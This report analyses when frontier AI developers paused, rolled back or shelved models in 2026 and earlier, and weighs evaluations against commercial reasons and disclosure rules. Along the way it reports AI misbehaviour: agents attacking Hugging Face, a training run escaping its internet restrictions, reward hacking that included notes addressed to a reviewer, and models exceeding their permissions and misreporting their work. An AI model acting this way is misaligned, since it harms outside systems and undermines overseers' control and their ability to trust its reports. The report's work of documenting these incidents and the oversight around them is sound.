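| GPT-2 (2019) | Quality of its writing | No framework existed | Release in steps | Full release after nine months | Publicity |
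| First Claude (2022) | No test cited; concern about speeding up AI progress | No framework existed | Research use only | Public launch in March 2023 | Product not yet ready |
| Voice Engine (2024) | Ability to imitate a voice from a short recording | OpenAI did not cite one | Access for selected partners | No wide release a year later; preset voices on sale | Legal risk |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Dangerous capability evaluations in cybersecurity | No, according to Anthropic | Access for selected partners | General release of a later model, Claude Fable 5 | Cost of running the model |
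| GPT-6 Astra (August 2026) | Dangerous capability evaluations in cybersecurity | Yes | Delay and stronger safeguards | Launch from 3 September, with advanced cyber uses restricted | Publicity; response to the Hugging Face attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Alignment evaluations | Unclear | Planned release cancelled | Base model kept; GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November | Publicity; political pressure; product quality |

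## Training runs and internal uses stopped, delayed or rolled back

A developer can also stop training a model or using it internally long before deciding whether to release it. Customers lose nothing they had been promised, so outsiders learn of these decisions almost entirely from what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a dozen such decisions in 2026.

To judge the influence of evaluations, outsiders need to know what triggered each decision. The trigger may be a planned evaluation, routine monitoring of a model in training or in use, an incident in which a model did something unauthorised, or an event outside the company. An incident can make a company more careful even if no evaluation worked, and sometimes the company becomes more careful because an evaluation failed.

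### Failures that OpenAI's evaluations had missed

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it let some employees use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model did things that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. In one case, it published results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on Slack. (The instructions for the benchmark it was working on asked for GitHub.)

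OpenAI paused employees' access, then restored it in limited form several weeks before publishing the account. It didn't give a date for the pause.

Monitored use triggered this pause, but evaluations helped end it. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system in place. The system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This is fairly weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI gave no figures and tested only situations it already knew about. Still, a count of only the evaluations that start pauses would miss those that influence when pauses end.

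### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. It immediately paused much of the inference (running trained models) in its research clusters, wherever a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed limited code execution, then decided case by case which work could safely resume.

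OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In a separate statement, OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products.

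OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the dates suggest that the attack started the training pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, by 30 July, Altman had said the attack forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra a week later. If Altman meant the two-week pause, the Astra results probably came too late to have caused it, though they may have affected how long other work stayed on hold.

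OpenAI paused training because its agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation, not because of their score. If they had achieved the same score without leaving the test environment, OpenAI might not have paused any training. Although the evaluation literally led to the pause, a case like this shouldn't count as evidence that evaluation results influence developers.

The clearest example of a dangerous capability evaluation stopping work came in August 2026. OpenAI tested Astra over several days and concluded on the night of 6 August, from the results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day and said the company was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra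 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development.

OpenAI paused some work because the result of a planned test triggered a rule written in advance. Work that met the controls continued, and other work could resume once OpenAI had moved it to a more secure environment. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The evaluation changed the conditions under which OpenAI developed Astra, but the company did not suggest that it had considered abandoning the model.

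The largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 1 September and said it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It did not say when the hold on the large run began. The Hugging Face attack and the Astra results probably both led to the hold, since the attack had exposed weaknesses in the training environment and the results made those weaknesses more dangerous.

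OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little compared with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to computing that year, so the delays were probably a greater burden. A company that only wanted to look careful could have done so with less spending and delay, although outsiders can't check how much research OpenAI delayed.

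Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Except for the Astra pause, no published rule clearly required what OpenAI did that summer, so its behaviour then is a poor guide to how it would respond to a similar event.

### The September pause

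The next pause was broader but started in a similar way, after a model in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and employees stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its procedure allowed 30 minutes for top-priority alerts, so if this was one, the company took much longer than it should have.

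Work resumed on 1 October after an eleven-day pause, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, a Swiss report based on an OpenAI blog post. During a security test, OpenAI had found configuration errors and software flaws it had not known about. It now trains its most capable models with stored web content instead of live internet access. On 23 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

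News reports disagree on some of the details. UA.News dates the incident to 2 September, probably because of a missing digit, since only 20 September fits an eleven-day pause. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), which covers the delayed release of GPT-6.1 Astra, links the pause to agents that had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI disclosed those cases at about the same time, and they may have added to its concern, but its report gives the 20 September incident as the reason for the pause, so on either account an incident triggered it.

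### Anthropic's rollback and its frozen environments

Anthropic described several similar decisions on 31 August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The earliest was in February, when it undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. Its monitoring had found signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and it piled on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments and continued. (A training environment is a set of tasks, with a way of scoring them, in which a model practises.)

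By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April, it therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Anthropic does not say that it stopped all training during the freeze, so this was a partial stop at most.

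To see whether such flaws matter, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model would attack outside systems to complete a task. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This makes it more plausible that the rollback and the freeze prevented something serious. But training on 80 flawed environments involves much more exposure than three days of mild cheating, so the experiment can't show what Mythos Preview would have become without the rollback.

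Also in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. One reason was that Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic did not attribute the change to a particular test.

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to review its own evaluation records, where it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. That summer, it responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review on 31 August.

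A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the letter argues that the company's own systems might never have caught the problem. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and has since added tests for such behaviour.

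Anthropic's latest known decision was to delay a run that had not started. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the company had raised its security and alignment standards and was not reacting to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

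It is hard to know how far to trust this account. In the same essay, Amodei proposed laws to control the pace of AI development, and his argument is stronger if his own company has already slowed down. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

### Triggers and disclosure lags

The table lists the decisions in approximate order. The lag is the time from a decision to its disclosure. The longest lags are best treated as upper limits, because another document may have mentioned the decision earlier. The table leaves out the 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic held before giving employees wide access to Mythos Preview, because the company had planned the review and the model passed.

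| What stopped | Trigger | Duration | Decided in 2026 | Disclosed in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three days of Mythos Preview training, undone | Routine monitoring | Three days of training lost | February | 31 August | 6 to 7 months |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | Routine monitoring and review | About a month | April | 31 August | 4 to 5 months |
| OpenAI: employees' access to a long-running model | Monitoring of internal use | Not disclosed | Probably by June | 20 July | At least several weeks |
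| OpenAI: research inference with code or internet tools | Incident | Varied | About 20 July | 18 August | About 4 weeks |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Mainly an incident | Two weeks | Probably 20 to 30 July | Altman's remark by 30 July; full account 18 August | Up to 10 days; 19 to 29 days for the full account |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Incident and planned capability evaluation | Until 28 August | Not disclosed | 18 August; restart on 1 September | Unknown; 4 days for the restart |
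| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Incidents, found after an outside event | Several weeks for most training environments | Late July or August | 31 August | Less than 6 weeks |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Planned capability evaluation | Varied | 6 or 7 August | 7 August | A day at most |
| OpenAI: one training run | Incident | Permanent | 20 September or soon after | By 27 September | A week at most |
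| OpenAI: other work with its most capable models | Incident | Eleven days | 20 September or soon after | By 27 September | A week at most |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Higher internal standards | At least six weeks | Not disclosed | By 30 November | Unknown |

A planned evaluation was the main trigger in only one of the eleven rows and a partial trigger in another. Counting routine monitoring as evaluation raises the total to five. Monitoring measures how a model behaves, but nobody sets a test or an acceptable result in advance. It belongs in the count if the question is whether companies respond to evidence about their models, but not if the question is whether formal tests before deployment work.

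The lags make stops seem rarer in the most recent months than they were. Based on the dates in the table, an outsider who checked on 30 June would have found no stops in training or internal use in the first half of 2026, although there had been at least two and probably three. The start of a pause can also become public before its end. Reports that OpenAI had resumed work on 1 October were still appearing more than three weeks later, so someone who missed the restart would have overestimated the length of the pause.

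The table can't show whether companies became quicker to disclose stops during the year, because it includes only stops that were public by 30 November. A stop made on 20 September had to become public within 71 days to be included. If another September stop takes as long to become public as the February rollback did, outsiders won't learn of it until spring 2027.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent infections, which laboratories report late. They correct for it by dividing the number of cases reported so far by the share usually reported in that time. If half of all stops became public within a month, three known stops from the past month would suggest a total of about six. But about ten cases, several without a known decision date, are too few to estimate that share well. The correction also doesn't account for stops that never become public.

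The lag before disclosure seems to depend on what triggered the decision. OpenAI disclosed the Astra pause within a day, under a published framework, and the September pause within a week of the incident. The two longest lags were for decisions that followed routine monitoring. Anthropic described both in a post about the July incidents, and without those incidents it might never have had a reason to publish them. The record of the last few months therefore probably overrepresents responses to incidents and omits some quiet corrections. Some of the missing corrections may have followed evaluations, so recent cases are not enough to conclude that only incidents make companies stop.

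### Pauses and abandoned runs

Almost all of these decisions were pauses. In a pause, the company keeps the model and expects to continue once some condition is met, so it mostly loses time. A company that abandons a run also loses whatever it can't reuse. Anthropic's rollback was somewhere in between, since the company abandoned three days of training but kept the rest.

A developer can abandon a paused run without announcing it. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September and has not said clearly what became of them. It may have resumed them or lost interest as newer models made them obsolete. Anyone who keeps a list of stops could count a pause as an abandonment if no restart is reported within a set time, perhaps six months.

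Only the run involved in the incident of 20 September ended for good, among those in the table. OpenAI wrote in the report quoted by Business Standard that it would not resume training "this particular model", although the reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly. That may help to explain the decision, because a company can fix a faulty reward and try again, but it is less obvious what to fix when the reward was right. OpenAI may still have trained a different model from the base model or an earlier checkpoint. The model's conduct during training, rather than a dangerous capability evaluation, led OpenAI to end the run.

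There is no known public record of a frontier developer permanently ending a training run because of a dangerous capability result. There are reasons to think such cases are rare, not just unreported. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development when a model is rated Critical, so a company that followed it fully would normally pause, add protections and continue. Theabilities that cause concern are also often valuable, which gives a developer reason to restrict access to the model instead of destroying it.

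But such endings would also be easy to miss. Suppose companies abandoned five runs in a year because of dangerous capability results, and each ending had a 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would hear of none is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If companies abandoned 20 runs, the chance would be 12%, so the lack of known cases is better evidence against a large number than against a small one. This assumes that each ending becomes public independently. If all the endings were at one secretive company, outsiders could easily miss all 20.

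The 10% is only an illustration, but the real figure could well be low. When a developer stops a run after a bad test result, nobody outside the company is harmed and customers don't lose a product. The developer may also not want to reveal that it came close to building something so dangerous, or to tell competitors which training methods produced it. If it later trains a safer model from the same base model, even most of its employees may remember this as an ordinary change of plan.

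## Models shelved for other reasons or for none stated

AI companies often drop or delay models because the results are disappointing, the models cost too much to run, or the company's strategy has changed. Before crediting an evaluation with stopping a model, an outsider needs to ask whether one of these reasons explains the decision equally well.

### Commercial, technical and legal reasons

The most basic reason for shelving a model is that it isn't good enough to justify the cost of offering it. By the time a developer decides whether to launch, it has already spent the training money, so the decision depends on whether customers will pay enough to cover running and supporting the model. A large model that beats a small one by a few points may not be worth selling.

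The cost of running a model rises roughly with the number of parameters it uses for each token. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens to run, but customers would pay at most $8 because a small model at $4 is nearly as good. The developer would lose at least $2 on every million tokens, and higher demand would increase the loss.

A shortage of chips can keep a company from releasing even a profitable model. Suppose a chip earns $3 an hour serving the large model and $5 an hour serving the small one. A company with idle chips would sell both, but a company with no idle chips would lose $2 an hour for each chip it moved from the small model to the large one. A company short of chips might also prefer to use them to train its next model.

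A developer may also keep a large model internal and use it to train cheaper ones, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude 3.5 Opus. This prevents competitors from distilling the large model, a threat developers take seriously. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain requests to Claude Fable 5 about distillation are passed to a weaker model, as are certain requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

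Lawyers may object to a release because of copyrighted training data, privacy or liability. In July 2024, for example, Meta said it would not offer its next models for images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation there. A company may also shelve a model because a new head of research prefers another project, or because the next generation is so close that launching the current one seems pointless.

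These reasons would leave different traces:

| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak results | The company discards several candidates or changes the training data; a smaller model is nearly as good | Strong scores in independent tests |
| Cost of running the model | A later release at a very high price, or only of a smaller version | The company sells a model that costs more to run |
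| Shortage of chips | Usage limits on all products; a release soon after new data centres open | Idle computing power |
| Use as a teacher | A technical report that names the model as a teacher | No sign that smaller models learned from it |
| Fear of copying | Access only through the company's own apps; hidden reasoning | The company lets anyone download a similar model |
| Legal risk | Court documents; release in some countries only | Release of another model trained on the same data |
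| Changed product plan | A reorganisation; an early successor | Work on the same model continues |

Few of these traces would rule out a safety reason. A company that found a dangerous tendency might also discard candidates, change the training data, limit access or move on to a successor. Ruling out a safety reason therefore requires fairly specific evidence, such as a record of what the company tried to improve and whether it succeeded.

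### Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro is a useful case because Google had promised it in public. In May 2026 the company released the small, fast Gemini 3.5 Flash and said in its announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, that it was also working on 3.5 Pro. Chief executive Sundar Pichai asked the audience at the company's developer conference to wait until the next month, according to a developer's blog post, *Gemini 3.5 Pro*.

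Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It then said it was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash and other models with partners, 9to5Google reported. *Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro as coding improvements fall short* adds that the company was in talks with the US government about model testing and AI safety frameworks. On 30 September, a spokesperson confirmed that Google no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the same day. The report gives no reason from Google for the cancellation.

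The reasons come from unnamed sources. 9to5Google relays a Bloomberg report that Google changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding in particular, but the results were disappointing. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough over Flash. The Journal's sources also said that Flash takes less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different improvements at once.

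These accounts fit what outsiders could see. Flash had set a high standard in May, when it beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro by 76.2% to 70.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The blogger took this as a good sign for 3.5 Pro, but it also meant that a new Pro model had to be even better to justify its cost. Flash kept improving, and by September Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of runs on a coding test, at an average cost of $2.36 per task for Flash and $11.84 for Opus. Google also said that its computing supply was limited, while demand from software developers had risen from 16 billion to 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter. Running a barely better Pro model would have left fewer chips for Flash.

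A dangerous capability evaluation is an unlikely explanation for the delay. If 3.5 Pro was hardly better than Flash, it was probably hardly more dangerous, and Google was selling Flash to the public. A bad alignment result is harder to rule out, because a model can be mediocre at coding and also deceptive, and the people who told reporters about the coding scores may not have known the results of other tests. But there is no public evidence of one. The talks with the government could have contributed to the delay, though Google still released several Flash models in the same months.

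During the delay, Demis Hassabis also stepped aside as head of Google DeepMind, and several leaders of the Gemini project left. New managers may have been more willing to give up on 3.5 Pro, or the poor results may have led to the changes in management. The Business Times mentions the departures but doesn't say whether they came before or after the poor results.

On 11 August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google did not confirm the cancellation until seven weeks later, and Shao found that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September. Anyone who relied on the website that day would have classified the model as late, although Google may already have cancelled it.

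The case is also hard to count, because Google cancelled one product but had discarded more than one candidate for it. Argon is larger than the earlier Pro models, so it probably isn't 3.5 Pro under a new name.

### Behemoth, Arrakis and R2

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, and Meta said it already beat some leading competitors on several mathematics and science tests. Meta also said it had used Behemoth to teach Llama 4 Maverick, a smaller model released the same day.

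Reports based on unnamed sources were less positive. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release to autumn or later, and that employees doubted it improved enough on earlier models to justify a launch. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that teams had stopped testing it after Meta set up a new AI laboratory. At least three reasons may have contributed: weak results, the reorganisation, and Meta's earlier use of the model to improve Maverick.

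OpenAI's Arrakis model became publicly known only after the company had dropped it. In October 2023, The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had intended Arrakis to make its chatbot cheaper to run but had abandoned it by the middle of that year because it was less efficient than expected. OpenAI had never announced the model, so customers had no reason to notice its absence.

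The Chinese developer DeepSeek never announced a release date for R2, the expected successor to its reasoning model R1. People familiar with its plans told Reuters in February 2025 that the company had intended to release R2 in early May. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train the model on Huawei chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Sources also mentioned slow data preparation and the chief executive's dissatisfaction with the model's progress. That month, DeepSeek released V3.1, a single model that could answer with or without long reasoning. This reduced the need for a separate reasoning model, so a delay caused by chips may have led DeepSeek to change its product plan.

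In these three cases, as with Gemini, reporters had to get the reasons from insiders, and the reports described commercial or technical trouble. The cases show that developers give up large and expensive models for reasons unrelated to safety, so a model's unexplained disappearance is weak evidence that an evaluation had an effect. They don't show that safety rarely stops models, because the publicity is unequal.

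### Anthropic's Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering the situation up to 15 July. It described two unreleased models, called Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even internally. Model 2 attracted far more attention because it was better than Mythos 5.

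It is not obvious how much better Model 2 was. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that it was slightly more capable overall, though less capable in some areas. Anthropic also called it a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz gives two sets of scores from the report. On AECI, an index of general capability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which he considers about a month of progress. On a measure of how far a model could replace Anthropic's own researchers, the difference was larger:

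| Model | Score on replacing Anthropic's researchers |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 the full range of general skills because it was intended for internal work. The table offers some support for this, since Mythos 5, which has customers, scored lower on research than the older Mythos Preview.

Employees used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the uses of Model 2 included writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering tasks. If Anthropic trained later models on that data, Model 2 helped shape them. Anthropic wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally, and told Axios that it was one of the many exploratory versions the company trains without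 intending to release them. That remark doesn't explain why Anthropic kept treating a good model as exploratory.

Readers supplied their own explanation for why Anthropic would not release Model 2. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary on the monitor's page *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, Anthropic will not release the model because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. The page carries a disclaimer that its information does not represent the OECD's official views.

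Anthropic's report raised the company's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, and disclosed a strong model with no release plans. The summary links these facts with "due to", but neither Anthropic's published explanation of the model nor its remark to Axios does so. The summary also presents a lack of current plans as a firm decision. A safety explanation for Model 2 would have seemed natural because OpenAI had slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra a week earlier over that model's hacking ability.

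Misalignment is not a very convincing explanation. Anthropic's risk assessment covered Mythos 5 and Model 2 together, yet the company offered Mythos 5 to approved organisations. It also let its own staff use Model 2 heavily, which would be strange if it thought the model was unusually likely to cause harm on its own. Concern about misuse is more plausible, since employees are not the attackers Anthropic worries about. But Anthropic already had a way to handle that concern. Axios reported that Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards that let Anthropic sell it to everyone. Hacking ability alone might therefore explain why Anthropic would restrict access to Model 2, but not why it didn't release the model at all.

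Mowshowitz suggested several possible reasons for withholding Model 2 and did not choose among them. The model might be highly specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might worry about helping others to advance faster. He also saw the relatively low adoption of Fable 5 as a sign that Anthropic might want to hold such a model back, presumably because few customers would pay for something even stronger.

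Model 2's short lead may be enough to explain why Anthropic did not release it. Preparing a model for customers takes time, and there would have been little point in doing that for a model about a month ahead. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of what it called its "latest and most capable" model. If Anthropic included internal models in that comparison, Model 2 had lost its lead within seven weeks of the report's coverage date. Nothing public shows whether the new model is connected to Model 2.

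If Anthropic's account is right, it had no plan to release Model 2, so the model was not shelved and should stay out of the denominator. But Anthropic itself decides which models are exploratory, and it could in principle apply that label after a bad test result. A release plan, or a statement that there was none, would be more informative if it were written before the tests.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

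A company can make a weak model look strong by saying it withheld the model for safety reasons, and critics accused OpenAI of something similar when it withheld GPT-2. That explanation is less plausible if the company keeps using the model for demanding work, or if it gives access to outside partners, who would soon notice if the model was mediocre. Both were true of Mythos Preview, so its stated safety reason is unlikely to be a cover for poor performance, though cost could still be a second reason.

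A commercial reason can also hide a safety finding, even when it is true. OpenAI could truthfully have described GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes exceeded its permissions and misreported its work, as merely not reliable enough for customers. A company can cite "quality" or "readiness" whether a model writes poor code or ignores its instructions. Outsiders might later find clues to the real problem, for instance if a company restricted employees' access to the model at the same time, or if its next system card introduced a test for a failing that no released model was known to have.

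Unnamed sources don't solve this problem, because most employees know only part of what happened. A researcher might see that the coding scores are poor, a sales manager might hear that the launch date has changed, and perhaps only a few people read the full safety assessment. Each could give a reporter an honest account that leaves out the decisive reason. Accounts from people in different parts of the company are therefore more useful than several from the same team.

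### When more than one reason would have been enough

Even a complete and honest list of reasons for shelving a model would not show which of them mattered. This report earlier defined an evaluation as the cause of a stop if the developer would have gone ahead with a better result. Under that definition, even a terrible safety result is not the cause if the developer would have cancelled the model anyway.

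Suppose a launch would bring in $100 million, before subtracting the cost of the safeguards needed because of a bad evaluation and the loss from running the model. The company cancels the launch if these add up to more than $100 million.

| Cost of safeguards | Loss from running the model | Decision | With a clean evaluation | With a cheap model to run | Which reason made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
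| $120 million | $20 million | Cancel | Launch | Cancel | The evaluation |
| $20 million | $120 million | Cancel | Cancel | Launch | The running cost |
| $60 million | $60 million | Cancel | Launch | Launch | Both |
| $120 million | $120 million | Cancel | Cancel | Cancel | Neither alone |

In the last row, the company could sincerely say that it cancelled the model for safety reasons, but it would have cancelled the model even without the evaluation. In the third row, neither cost alone was enough to prevent a launch, so removing either one would have led to a launch. Assigning a single reason to each decision not to launch would therefore get both rows wrong.

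Overlapping reasons can also inflate counts of the models that evaluations stopped. Suppose developers cancel 100 models. Safety concerns alone were enough to stop 30 of them, and business reasons alone were enough to stop 80. Ten models then had sufficient reasons of both kinds, so evaluations made the difference for only 20. If companies mention safety whenever it was a sufficient reason, outsiders will count 30. If business reasons alone were enough to stop 95 instead, the overlap grows to 25 and evaluations made the difference for only five, but outsiders would still count 30.

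Among the most capable models, those that are expensive to run and those that are dangerous probably overlap a lot, because a bigger model tends to cost more to run and may also be better at hacking or biology. Mythos Preview may be an example of both. A model that disappoints its developer is less likely to have dangerous capabilities, as Gemini 3.5 Pro suggests.

An evaluation can matter even when other reasons would have stopped the release. If a bad result leads a company to cut off employees' access in June, and the finance department would have cancelled the product in August, the evaluation has prevented two months of risky internal use. The result may also change how the company trains its next model. A comparison of which models were released would not show either effect.

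## What disclosure rules require for unreleased models

Rules such as California's SB 53, the EU's AI Act, US securities law and the developers' own safety frameworks now require reports on frontier models, including some that customers never get. None of them specifically requires a developer to tell the public that it abandoned a model, or why, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and insiders.

| Rule | Does it cover a model that is never released? | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Does the public see it? |
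|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: release report | No | Giving third parties access | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53: summary on internal use | Yes, if the developer assessed the risk of internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| EU AI Act: notification | Only in some cases | Knowing that the model meets a computing threshold | European Commission | Probably not, if the developer cancels the model |
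| EU Code of Practice: model report | Not as a rule | Placing the model on the EU market | EU AI Office | A summary at most |
| Anthropic's policy: risk report | Some models in internal use | Every three to six months | The public | Yes, with redactions |
| Anthropic's policy: 30-day analysis | Some models in internal use | Anthropic's own judgement that the model poses significantly greater risks | The public | Yes |
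| OpenAI's framework: published results | Not as a rule | A major release | The public | Yes |
| US securities law | Yes, if the decision matters to investors | A public share offering or a later periodic report | Regulator and investors | Yes |

### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model they deploy. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can abandon a model before release without publishing anything about it.

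The quarterly summaries go further, because they cover internal use. A developer must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, but if it abandoned a model during training, it may have no assessment to summarise. If employees did use the model, the state should learn about the assessment, but the summary need not mention that the company later withdrew the model. The law exempts the summaries from California's public records act, so journalists cannot request them.

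Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such an incident could involve an unreleased model. From 2027, California will publish anonymised totals of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the Californian law closely but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

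SB 53 makes companies follow their published frameworks, so it matters which document counts as the framework. Anthropic notes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it deals with requirements like SB 53's in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's promises to report on internal models remain voluntary in California.

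### Whether the EU must hear about a run that never reaches the market

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for "systemic risk", or after the provider learns that it will. The law presumes that a model meets this condition once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they often know before training ends that a model will pass this threshold, as an introductory passage of the law also points out. The duty to notify can therefore begin while a model is still being trained.

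However, a "provider" of such a model is someone who places it on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company therefore probably need not notify the Commission of a training run if it never intends to offer the resulting model in the EU.

A company that intends to sell a model should notify the Commission early. If it does so in March and cancels the model in June after a bad test, the Commission will know of a model that the public may never hear about. But Article 52 does not require the company to report the cancellation or its reason, so the Commission might not be able to tell a cancelled model from a delayed one.

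Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. Another introductory passage exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if it does not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal models count as on the market. A model that filters every customer's requests would probably count. A teacher model, whose outputs trained the product, is less certain, because the company needed it to make the product but does not need it to run the service.

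The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the EU AI Act, adds little to the disclosure rules for cancelled models. Companies that sign it promise to give the EU AI Office a detailed safety report on each model, but the report is due around the time they place the model on the market.

### Company policies and share offerings

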